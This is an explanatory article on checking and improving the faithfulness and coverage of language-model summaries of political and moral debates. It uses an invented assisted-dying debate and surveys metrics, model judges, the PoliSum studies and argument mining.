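# Faithful summaries of moral and political arguments by language models: how to check them and how to improve them

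## What a fair summary of a dispute has to preserve

Automatic summarisation uses software to shorten one or more texts while keeping the main content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. People ask them to summarise parliamentary debates, responses to public consultations, newspaper columns and philosophy papers, and many readers never open the original.

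Moral and political disputes are hard to summarize fairly. A dispute includes the reasons on each side, how firmly people hold them, the limits they put on their claims, and which argument answers which. A summary can omit one side's best argument even if every sentence in it is accurate. What a summary has to preserve depends on the model's task.

### How a language model summarises

Many earlier programs worked by extraction. They scored the sentences of the source (the text or set of texts being summarised) and copied out the highest-scoring ones. A language model works by abstraction, which means that it writes new sentences. It produces the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the source, the instruction it was given and the words already written. This procedure does not tie any sentence of the summary to a particular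 sentence of the source, so the model can merge two speakers' points, turn a "may" into a "will", or add a reason that people usually give for a position but that nobody in this source gave.

Rewriting lets a summary combine several people's views in one sentence, but it also allows in content that the source does not support. Deas and McKeown (2024) illustrate this trade-off in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*. They used the archive of The Flip Side, which collects passages from left-leaning and right-leaning American commentators on one issue and prints a one-sentence summary of each side. To find the limit of copying, they picked out the source sentence closest to each published summary. These sentences had a word-overlap score of only about 13 out of 100 with the published summaries, while the eleven models they tested scored between about 22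 and 28. On AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a source supports a text, the copied sentences scored about 97 out of 100 and the models between 12 and 54. A copied sentence is bound to do well on AlignScore, and Deas and McKeown treat the measure as only an approximation of what they wanted to know. The models are also old by now, but the trade-off comes from the task itself.

The writer of a short summary, whether a person or a model, must also choose which reasons to include. The passages on one issue in this collection run to about 1,300 tokens, and each published summary has about 20, so almost everything has to be left out. In the entry on the Hollywood strike, the sentence for the left keeps the worry that AI threatens jobs, and the sentence for the right keeps the view that the industry's "embrace of leftist politics" is to blame.

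### An invented debate and two summaries of it

The following debate is invented, and it will serve as the test case throughout. The proposal is to legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. Supporters make four points:

- F1: Dying adults should be free to decide how and when their lives end.
- F2: In a small minority of cases, palliative care (treatment that eases symptoms without curing the illness) cannot relieve a patient's suffering.
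- F3: People already travel abroad to die.
- F4: Two doctors would check every request for signs of pressure, which answers A1.

Opponents make three:

- A1: Vulnerable people may feel pressure to ask for death.
- A2: Eligibility may widen over time, as it has in some countries but not in others.
- A3: Six-month prognoses are often wrong.

Each of the seven is a key point, a short statement of one distinct reason for or against a position. Here is Summary 1:

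> Supporters argue that dying adults should be free to decide how and when their lives end. They point out that palliative care cannot relieve suffering in a small minority of cases, and that people already travel abroad to die. Opponents warn that vulnerable people may feel pressure to ask for death. Supporters reply that two doctors would check every request for signs of pressure. Opponents add that eligibility may widen, as it has in some countries but not in others, and that six-month prognoses are often wrong.

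And here is Summary 2:

> Supporters argue that dying adults should be free to decide how and when their lives end. They point out that palliative care cannot relieve some suffering, and that people already travel abroad to die. Opponents warn that vulnerable people may feel pressure to ask for death. Supporters reply that two doctors would check every request for signs of pressure.

Summary 2 reads well, and a reader who had not seen the debate would have no reason to distrust it. Two measures help to describe what is wrong with it. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's content that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's main points that the summary includes. Written as fractions:

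faithfulness = statements in the summary that the source supports ÷ all statements in the summary

coverage = main points of the source that the summary includes ÷ all main points of the source

Faithfulness is a precision measure and coverage is a recall measure, so a summary can do well on one while failing the other. A single accurate sentence about F3 would be faithful but would cover only one of the seven points. The debate supports everything in Summary 2, which covers five of the seven points, or 71%. That percentage does not show that the summary includes all four of the supporters' points but only one of the opponents' three.

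The loss is worse than it looks from the count, because the one objection Summary 2 keeps, A1, is also the only one in the debate that supporters have answered. A reader of Summary 2 sees opponents raise a single worry and supporters immediately answer it. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) describes the straw man fallacy as including the selection of an opponent's weaker arguments as well as the invention of weak ones. Even if Summary 2 wasn't meant to mislead, it has much the same effect on the reader as a straw man.

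Summary 2's treatment of F2 is a smaller fault and harder to see. A caveat is a stated limit on a claim, such as its scope, conditions or exceptions. The caveat on F2 is "in a small minority of cases", and the caveat on A2 is "as it has in some countries but not in others". A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain, like "may" in A1. Summary 2 keeps that hedge but drops the caveat on F2. The shortened claim is still true, since if palliative care fails a small minority of patients, there is suffering it cannot relieve. But the reader can no longer tell whether such suffering is rare or normal at the end of life, which would matter a good deal to many people in deciding their position.

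### Four tasks and what counts as right in each

People use the word "summary" for several different requests. It helps to separate four of them.

| Task | What the model receives | What decides whether the output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Restating one argument | One speaker's argument | The premises, the conclusion and the step between them, as the speaker gave them |
| Summarising one side | Texts from several sides | The texts of that side only |
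| Summarising a whole debate | Texts from several sides | All the texts, including which arguments reply to which |
| Answering a political question | A question and no source | A standard that the evaluator has to choose |

Small changes of scope cause much of the distortion when an argument is restated. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. One recurring fault they found was that premises became too general. For example, where the author meant that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms, the rewritten premise covered all medicines. They hold that a restatement should be accurate, include every premise the argument needs (completeness), and leave out any it doesn't need (parsimony).

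To summarize one side of a dispute, known as a perspective summary, a model must first work out which passages belong to that side. If a summary of the opponents' case included the two-doctor check, it would credit a real point from the debate to the wrong side. Deas and McKeown break the task into five parts. The summary has to convey what the dispute is about, which way the side leans, how strongly people hold the view ("praises" is stronger than "supports") and how far the members of the side agree among themselves. Any reasons it gives must also come from the passages. Six political science students rated a sample of summaries on these points. On whether the reasons came from the passages, the publication's own summaries averaged 1.8, against 2.9 for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. The published sentences were half as long, which left less room for reasons. Still, the result is a reason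 to check summaries against the source rather than against a human-written summary, since a professional editor can depart from the source as a model can.

A summary of a whole debate also has to preserve which points reply to which. F4 replies to A1 and makes little sense without it. A summary that listed all seven points in two separate columns would include every reason but would not show that F4 is a reply.

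This way of checking needs a source, so it can't be used when someone simply asks a model for the arguments for and against assisted dying. A good answer would almost have to include the sanctity of life, one of the best-known objections, even though adding it to a summary of the invented debate would be unfaithful because no speaker mentioned it. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which arguments belong in a good answer, who counts as a representative holder of each view, and whether giving equal treatment to two positions with unequal evidence would be false balance.

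*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes one such decision in a prompt. A model asked to argue for a position is instructed to give "the best case defenders of that position would give" and to end with opposing views or disputes about the facts. The prompt makes an exception for very extreme positions. These choices are defensible, but an evaluator who preferred the arguments that most supporters actually use, or who drew the line around extreme positions elsewhere, would mark the same answers differently.

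The wording of the question also matters more when no source text constrains the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared how seven openly downloadable models answered politically loaded versions of the same questions. Contested terms moved the stance of the answers by an average of 0.88 points on the study's scale, and political assumptions built into the question moved it by 1.22. In some matched pairs, the answer switched to the opposite side. "Assisted suicide" and "medical aid in dying" are contested terms of this kind, so anyone evaluating answers to open questions has to settle on the wording of the question first.

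### Faithful and charitable restatement

Even with a source to hand, doing justice to an argument can mean restating it faithfully or restating it charitably, and the results can be quite different. In F3, supporters observed that people already travel abroad to die, and added nothing further. This does not by itself support a change in the law, because people travel abroad to do many things that their own country has good reason to forbid. A faithful restatement keeps that gap in the argument, while a charitable one might fill it by adding that only the well-off can afford the journey and that the manner of a person's death should not depend on money. The charitable version is a better argument, but nobody in the debate made it.

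John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who know only their own side of a question have little ground for believing even that side. He thought they should hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers, who present them with refutations attached. A summary is the kind of second-hand statement Mill distrusted, which is a reason to keep it close to what the believers said. Mill added that where an important truth has no living opponents, one should imagine them and give them the strongest arguments a clever devil's advocate could find. The same chapter thus contains two ideas of fairness, faithfulness to opponents who exist and charity toward those who have to be imagined.

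Textbooks on reasoning adopted the charitable idea and called it the principle of charity. Johnson's *Charity Begins at Home*, a 1981 article on informal logic, adopted a strong version, in which a critic should provide "the best possible interpretation of the material under consideration". According to Adler's *Why Be Charitable?*, Johnson's main reason was ethical, a general duty to deal fairly with others. His second reason was prudential, that critics serve their own interests by finding the reading with the most sense and force.

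Govier replied in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* that the principle was ambiguous and that one strong reading of it did harm. In the closing paragraph, Govier complains that this reading leads to the "whitewashing of poor arguments" and "confuses interpretation with reconstruction". The complaint applies more strongly to a summary than to a critical essay, because readers of an essay know that a critic is at work and can often look up the original, while readers of a summary will usually credit any improvement to the speaker.

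In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Daniel Dennett turns the charitable idea into four practical rules, which he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and which The Marginalian reprints in *How to Criticize with Kindness* (2014). A critic should first restate the target's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the target answers, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, particularly unusual ones, and mention anything learned from the target. The critic may offer a word of rebuttal only after that. The rules are meant to make an opponent more willing to listen to criticism, which is not a summariser's aim. A speaker's approval also doesn't prove that a summary is faithful, because the speaker may gladly accept a better argument than the one they gave. But the people who hold a view should still have a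 say in whether someone else has stated it properly. The ideological Turing test turns this idea into an experiment by checking whether a position's holders can tell an outsider's statement of it from an insider's.

A steelman is the strongest version of a position, and it goes beyond Rapoport's first rule because it may be stronger than anything the position's holders said. Rob Bensinger, in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls steelmanning a useful skill but not one to use in most arguments. Aikin and Casey hold that strengthening an opponent's case can itself be a fallacy, which they call the iron man.

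Designers of automatic systems have had to take a side in this argument, and their results show how the choice can make a restatement less faithful. For *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) built a program that restates criticisms from scientific peer reviews as premises and a conclusion. Logic software checks that the premises entail the conclusion, and a language model then checks the restatement for "Accuracy & Charity". Human annotators rated the restatements 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness. When Ryu, Chu and colleagues ran the same program on arguments from newspapers, debating handbooks and other general sources, every restatement was still logically valid. But a model judge (a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater) preferred the restatements from their newer system in nearly four out of five comparisons that did not end in a tie. The judge was instructed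 not to reward a restatement for "fixing" the logic of the original, and human checks found that it followed its instructions with about 90% accuracy. The older program had assumed that every argument was deductive and free of fallacies, so it gave loose, everyday reasoning a rigour that the originals lacked.

Some filling-in is still unavoidable. In the arguments that Ryu, Chu and colleagues collected, about 41% of the premises in an average restatement were ones the author had left unstated. In A3, "six-month prognoses are often wrong" is an objection only because the proposed law would rely on such prognoses, and a restatement that spells this out adds nothing that the opponents did not plainly mean. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that have unstated parts, allows annotators to add a missing premise only if they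 can name a recognised pattern of reasoning that the speaker was relying on, such as argument from authority or from cause to effect. For arguments that are not strictly deductive, Ryu, Chu and colleagues use a simpler method and add a premise stating that if the given reasons are true, then the conclusion is true. For F3, that premise would be "if people already travel abroad to die, the law should change", which shows the weak step without fixing it.

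A faithful summary can still use charity to choose between possible meanings when a speaker's words are ambiguous. In such cases, the newer system is instructed to choose the strongest sensible reading. This is closer to how W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson used the principle. *A New Approach to Charity* recounts that they used it in working out what a speaker means. Adding the point about money to F3 goes beyond interpretation, because it attributes to the speaker an argument they didn't make. Summary 1 reports F3 without that addition, as the supporters left it, which is correct for a summary of that debate. Someone preparing to argue for the proposal may want the stronger version and can ask for it separately, with the additions marked as the model's.

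## Checking each statement in the summary against the source

To work out how faithful a summary is, someone has to decide whether the source supports each statement in it. A careful reader can do this for Summary 2 in a couple of minutes, but checking thousands of summaries of long debates by hand is far too slow, so researchers use programs. These programs differ a good deal in what they compare and what they compute.

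### Comparing words

ROUGE (2004) counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. Its recall score is the number of shared words divided by the length of the reference, and its precision score is the same number divided by the length of the summary.

Suppose Summary 1 is the reference for Summary 2. All 59 words of Summary 2 also occur in Summary 1, which has 87 words, so precision is 100% and recall is 68%. The "some" in "some suffering" accidentally matches the "some" in "some countries", which belongs to an objection that Summary 2 leaves out. If Summary 2 had said the two doctors "would not check" every request, it would have reversed F4. But the word "not" also occurs in Summary 1, so precision would stay at 100% and recall would rise to 69%.

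BERTScore, from 2020, can match words with similar meanings, such as "pain" and "suffering", which ROUGE would treat as unrelated. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. But "legal" and "illegal" also appear in similar contexts, so a summary that reverses a claim can still score well.

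Both measures inherit any faults in the reference summary. The ratings of The Flip Side's own sentences showed that a professional summary can give reasons its source does not contain. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the summary directly with the source, but counting similar words still doesn't establish that the source supports a claim.

### Testing for support

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model is a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, a program from 2022, applies such a model to summaries. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), it scores each summary sentence against every source sentence, keeps the best score, and averages these best scores across the summary.

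That procedure has trouble with sentences that combine several points, as summary sentences often do. The second sentence of Summary 2, for example, joins F2 to F3. If the speakers made those points in separate sentences, no single source sentence entails the whole summary sentence, so it can get a low score even though the debate supports all of it. Newer systems therefore split the summary first. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, which breaks a text into small claims and compares each with stretches of the source of several lengths. It flags the whole text if the source clearly contradicts any one claim. If it averaged the claims' scores instead, a summary with one reversed statement out of five would still score 80%.

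Other programs, such as QAGS and QAFactEval, generate questions from the summary, answer each one from the summary and again from the source, and compare the answers. For Summary 2, a question might be "Who would check every request?", and the answer from both texts is "two doctors". But because the questions come from the summary, none would be about widening eligibility or wrong prognoses, and leaving out those objections would not lower the summary's score.

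AlignScore (2023) and MiniCheck (2024) are models trained specifically to decide whether one text supports another. AlignScore was trained on data from several tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact checking, and compares each summary sentence with a longer chunk of the source than SummaC does. MiniCheck was trained on artificial factual errors. It has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and *Can We Trust the Judges?* reports that it matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

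That benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, whose *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as deciding whether a given text logically supports a statement. This is narrower than deciding whether the statement is true, which is what some well-known measures do. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scored summaries with four programs that split them into claims and check those against outside knowledge. Human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than model-written ones. These scores measure accuracy in general, so they could be misleading for a political debate. If a speaker quoted a wrong figure, a summary that faithfully repeated it would score lower than one that silently corrected it.

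### How good the checkers are in late 2026

A model judge receives the source, the summary and written instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that five of these models held the top places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026.

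The leaderboard ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. The best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45% over the benchmark's eleven datasets. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, reached 79.51%, a difference far too small to matter. Their system splits a claim into parts, questions models from three providers about them, and accepts a contradiction only when two of the models agree.

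An evaluator learns more from the two rates than from their average. Over the full test, the combined system accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. One of its decision models, used alone, accepted 89% and caught 67%. Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 statements, 10 of them unsupported. The combined system would catch about 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 90, so two flags in three would be false alarms. The single model would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 10. With either one, a person still has to check the flagged statements, and some unsupported ones will get through.

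Results on speech are worse than the averages suggest. Two of the eleven datasets contain summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, the closest the benchmark comes to political debate. On the interviews, the combined system caught only 58% of unsupported claims, and the two decision models that read every claim caught 47% and 43% on their own. On the council meetings, the figures were 73%, 65% and 61%. Performance was also poor on full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, where the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and one of the decision models caught 21. On these articles, about half of the combined system's gains over that model came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. The errors that only the combined system caught included summaries that had swapped two sides, which is about the worst error a summary of a dispute can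 contain.

Current models make enough errors to make checking worthwhile. Vectara, which runs a public leaderboard, has each model summarise the same articles and uses a trained detector to score each summary from 0 to 1, counting any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. These rates depend on the detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's work, also introduces a model judge, prompted with examples of hallucinations that people had marked, because existing detectors had proved limited.

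### How far to trust a model judge

Good judge models come fairly close to people at deciding whether a source supports a statement. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing any model's answers. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The weakest, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on as many as 29%. *DocScope* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 matched human labels about 91% of the time on answers to questions about long documents. The human annotators on that project agreed with their own majority about 92% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

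Coverage is harder to judge, for people as well as models. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), three students and a model judge rated how well summaries covered videos. The students' scores correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.78, and the judge's scores correlated with the students' average at 0.71. That is good enough to compare systems over hundreds of summaries, but unreliable for judging any single summary.

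In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted eight kinds of mistake into news summaries and studied how two open judge models arrived at their ratings. Swapped names and reversed meanings lowered the ratings most, to 1 or 2 out of 5, while a wrong verb tense lowered them much less. This ordering is sensible and would suit a political summary, where swapped names and reversed meanings are serious errors. But Vasava and Jiang kept only the cases in which the rating changed, so the experiment can't show how often a judge overlooks a mistake. *SAUCE* (2026), reviewing earlier work, warns that judges often miss small contradictions in fluent text. The experiment also didn't test omissions, because all eight kinds of mistake concerned something the summary stated.

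Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for twelve biases, including a bias toward longer answers, and found severe ones in most of them. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgments between human and model-written summaries. All but one of the judges picked the model's summary more often when its wording overlapped less with the human's. An evaluator who asks a judge to choose between an editor's summary of a debate and a chatbot's should expect the chatbot's to have an advantage.

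Some of these problems come from asking a judge for one overall score, and asking narrower questions can help. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, have the judge score a text from 1 to 10 on many separate questions and train a small network on English examples to turn the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, this raised balanced accuracy from 70.1% with a single prompt to 74.9%. A panel of models that debated the verdict did worse than the single prompt, at 64.4%. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) checks summaries in two passes. One matches key facts from the conversation against the summary, and the other verifies each fact in the summary against the conversation. Before relying on model judges, the researchers tested seven of them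 against human labels for 120 summaries.

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did not take that last step. It had Qwen3-32B grade political summaries from 1 to 5 for coverage, factual alignment, coherence and neutrality, and left evaluation by human experts to future work. The scores are therefore only Qwen's ratings, and the two studies that have tested political summaries give some reason to doubt that a political scientist would agree with them.

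### Summaries of the left and of the right

The first is by Deas and McKeown, whose dataset, PoliSum, holds 907 issues from The Flip Side. They gave eleven models the mixed passages on each issue and asked for one summary of the left's views and one of the right's. The models ranged from older summarisers such as BART and T5 to GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Since models tend to favour whatever comes first, they ran each issue twice, once starting with a passage from the left and once with one from the right.

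Deas and McKeown concluded that all eleven models struggled to stay faithful to the intended perspective, based on how far their AlignScores fell below those of copied sentences. Even GPT-4o averaged only 41 out of 100 for the left and 52 for the right. However, the six political science students gave GPT-4o higher average marks than the publication's own sentences on all five aspects of a perspective. They rated 80 outputs per system, with two students rating each output. The weaker models T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B took about as much wording from the wrong side's passages as from the correct side's. The larger models drew mainly on the correct side, which suggests that they could tell the two apart.

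Some of the low faithfulness may reflect errors by AlignScore, which looks unreliable on one pair of summaries, both by Llama-3.0-70B. They covered the testimony of William Barr, then the US attorney general, about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Deas and McKeown found no noticeable faithfulness errors in either summary, but AlignScore gave the right's summary 94.4 and the left's 0.8.

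The pair is an extreme case of a wider pattern. For most of the models, AlignScore and SummaC gave significantly higher scores to summaries of the right, while BERTScore and a similar measure, BLEURT, gave higher scores to summaries of the left. ROUGE, which uses no language model, showed few significant differences. Deas and McKeown suspect that the models inside these measures have political biases. The two groups of measures are meant to capture different things, so the summarisers could in principle have covered the left better and reported the right more faithfully. Given the Barr pair, that seems less likely than bias in the measures. A difference in AlignScore alone is therefore not enough to show that a summariser treats one side worse.

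Deas and McKeown also tried to automate some of the students' other ratings, such as whether a summary stated the side's stance correctly and how strongly it expressed the view. These measures ranked Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-4o in roughly the same order as the students did. For individual summaries, though, the measures had almost no correlation with the students' ratings (between −0.10 and 0.09).

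All eleven models also took most from the first passage they were given and less from later ones, though this tendency was weakest in GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. A faithfulness check wouldn't detect this, because a summary that relies entirely on the first speaker can still be entirely accurate.

### A test with known answers

It helps to test a measure on summaries whose correct scores are known. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) made a set of such summaries from the PoliSum passages.

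Five graduate students each took ten documents, a document being the collected passages from one side on one issue. In each passage they highlighted the excerpt that carried the main argument, if there was one. A language model rewrote every excerpt as a one-sentence key point. The researchers then needed bad points to mix in, and they obtained them in two ways. They had the model reverse some of the key points, so that criticism of a policy became praise, and they borrowed key points from the other side. By combining good and bad points in different proportions they produced 370 pairs of a document and a summary. Each summary's correct scores follow from how they built it:

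coverage = good points included ÷ all key points in the document

faithfulness = good points included ÷ (good points included + bad points included)

One of their examples concerns Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida. The document from the left makes three key points: DeSantis has authoritarian tendencies, his proposed election police threaten democracy, and Florida's restrictions contradict the claim that it is the freest state. The poor summary includes the first and third points but reverses the second by praising the election police for protecting elections. It also adds a point about Trump from the right's passages. The summary includes two of the document's three key points, so its coverage is 0.67. Two of its own four points are faithful to the document, so its faithfulness is 0.5.

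Ri and colleagues ran twelve measures on the 370 pairs and compared the results with the correct scores in two ways. Spearman correlation shows how well a measure ranks the summaries, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The win rate is how often a measure gives the better of two summaries of the same document the higher score, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The model judge, a small open model called Mistral-7B, scored each summary from 1 to 5.

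| Measure | Meant to capture | Correlation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (recall) | Coverage | 0.473 | 0.780 |
| BERTScore (recall) | Coverage | 0.527 | 0.815 |
| Model judge | Coverage | 0.707 | 0.739 |
| ROUGE-L (precision) | Faithfulness | 0.333 | 0.714 |
| BERTScore (precision) | Faithfulness | 0.366 | 0.655 |
| SummaC | Faithfulness | −0.016 | 0.315 |
| MiniCheck | Faithfulness | 0.578 | 0.747 |
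| AlignScore | Faithfulness | 0.650 | 0.773 |
| Model judge | Faithfulness | 0.706 | 0.537 |

SummaC did no better than chance, probably because the summaries combine several key points in one long sentence, which no single sentence in the source entails. AlignScore did well on faithfulness, but its correlation with coverage was only 0.261, so it is a poor measure of how much a summary leaves out.

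The gap between the two columns is largest for the model judge. It has the best correlation with faithfulness in the table, yet it picks the better of two summaries barely more often than chance. Its coarse scale probably explains part of this. For example, two summaries of one document might have correct faithfulness scores of 1.0 and 0.75, and two summaries of another 0.5 and 0.25. If a judge gives the first pair 4 each and the second pair 2 each, the correlation over all four is 0.89, because the judge has separated the good pair from the bad one. But the win rate only compares summaries of the same document, and the judge has tied both of those comparisons. If ties count as failures, its win rate is zero. Results from a larger judge, Llama-3.3-70B, fit this explanation. Its correlation with faithfulness was 0.735 but its win rate was only 0.343, which is hard to get without many ties.

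The coverage prompt used the same five-point scale and managed a win rate of 0.739, so ties can't be the whole story. The faithfulness prompt had another defect. It told the judge to check for unsupported claims and also for missing arguments, and reserved the top mark for summaries that included all of the main ones. By the formula, a summary with one accurate point and nothing else has a faithfulness of 1.0. A judge that followed the prompt would mark it down. Ri and colleagues tried this prompt with seven judge models, and in four of them the "faithfulness" score tracked coverage more closely than it tracked faithfulness. They decided against using a judge for their faithfulness results and used AlignScore instead, with the judge for coverage. (They went on to use judge scores to select and train better summaries.)

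The win rate matters more for choosing between two summaries of the same debate, and plain BERTScore had a higher win rate than the model judge on coverage. The correlation matters more for comparing summaries of many different debates. Judges in late 2026 are much stronger than Mistral-7B and would probably do better on this test, but with the same prompt they would still be scoring two things at once.

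The test was also easy in some respects. Its bad points were complete reversals or arguments from the opposing side, and its good points were whole and clearly worded. It contained no summaries that weakened a point or dropped a condition. People also had to judge what counted as a key point. In a later part of the study, when two annotators highlighted key points in the same source document, about two-thirds of their excerpts matched, compared with about a quarter for random highlighting.

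### Scoring the assisted dying summary

Ri and colleagues' formulas apply to one side at a time, which is what Summary 2 needs.

| Side | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 |
| Opponents | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

Summary 2 gets full marks when its statements are checked individually, however accurate the checker is, because deleting an argument cannot create an unsupported statement. A source that contains three objections entails a summary that contains one of them. Someone who wanted to mislead readers about this debate could delete all three objections and still score 1.0. Coverage reveals the problem only if the evaluator calculates it separately for each side, because the overall figure of 71% looks respectable.

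*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found the same weakness using motor races, for which the researchers had a complete record of what happened. Ranking models by the share of their statements that the record supported gave a different order from a score that also counted the facts they left out. When the researchers instructed models to state every fact they could support, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models improved.

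The table above also gives Summary 2 full marks on F2, even though the summary drops the caveat "in a small minority of cases". A statement check accepts the shortened claim because the original entails it. Key-point matching accepts it because the summary includes the point about palliative care. A stricter evaluator could write the caveat into the key point and require a full match, which would lower the supporters' coverage to 3 ÷ 4. But Ri and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to make its paraphrase "as short as possible", so a caveat could easily disappear from the key point before anyone compares it with a summary.

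In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested whether a program could detect such losses. They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary in each pair left out a single fact. In 24 pairs, that fact was a qualification. Their method changes the source but not the summary, and compares the probability a language model assigns to the summary's words before and after the change. For F2, it would replace "a small minority of cases" in the debate with, say, "about half of cases". A summary that mentions the small minority should become less probable. Summary 2 never mentions it, so its probability should hardly change.

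Karkehabadi and colleagues scored the method by how often it rated an incomplete summary as more likely to have an omission than a complete one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models. An entailment model, the best of the checks that only compared the fact with the summary's text, scored 0.64. But much of the method's advantage came from sensitivity to wording. When they corrected for how much the probabilities moved after a harmless paraphrase of the source, its scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone also has to specify which fact to look for, so for F2 they would first have to notice that "in a small minority of cases" was worth keeping.

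## Mapping the arguments for and against, and comparing the maps

The assisted dying debate is invented, so its seven key points were known from the start. In a real debate, someone has to find the points in the transcript before anyone can count how many a summary keeps. Argument mining uses software to find the claims and reasons in a text and work out how they are related. A program can turn the result into an argument map, a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose links show which arguments support or attack others. An evaluator can compare a map of the debate with a map of the summary to check whether a proposal faces about as much opposition in both.

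### Finding the arguments

A mining program first cuts a speech into pieces and sets aside those that aren't part of an argument, such as the speaker's thanks to the chair. It then labels each remaining piece as a claim (something the speaker wants others to accept) or a premise (a reason for accepting a claim). Finally, it labels each pair of pieces according to whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. In the invented debate, it should label A3 as attacking the bill, F4 as attacking A1, and F3 as having no bearing on F4. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation in a long debate. Seven arguments form 21 pairs, but a parliamentary debate with 198 arguments has 19,503.

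In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 46 argumentation tasks, 16 of which were mining tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.60 on mining when the prompt included a few worked examples. (F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.) Dividing the text into pieces was especially hard. On one collection of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.21, and the best model trained for that task scored 0.27. The scoring was strict, and a piece that began one word too early counted as wrong. But *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) also reports that most of its system's errors came from locating the pieces, and fewer from labelling or linking them. Even its best F1 for predicting which pieces are linked, on medical abstracts, was about 0.52.

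One way around the problem is to treat each sentence as a piece. In part of *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences on eight topics, such as abortion and the death penalty, and asked whether each was an argument for, an argument against or no argument. GPT-5.2 was right 78% of the time. It was right 92% of the time on entries from debating websites, where every entry was an argument and the model only had to pick the side. The most common mistake on the sentences was to read a neutral one as an argument, perhaps because a prompt that asks for arguments encourages a model to find them. Parliamentary speeches are full of courtesies and procedural remarks, so this mistake could put many false nodes on a map. Asking in four different wordings and taking the majority answer raised accuracy on the sentences by about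 four percentage points on average, but only about two for GPT-5.2.

High accuracy on a familiar dataset can also be misleading. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) trained and tested four models on 17 English datasets of sentences that people had labelled as arguments or non-arguments. All four were relatives of BERT, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. The best models averaged 0.79 on new sentences from the dataset they had trained on, where guessing would score about 0.5. On the other datasets, 97% of the results fell below 0.79 and 62% fell below 0.65.

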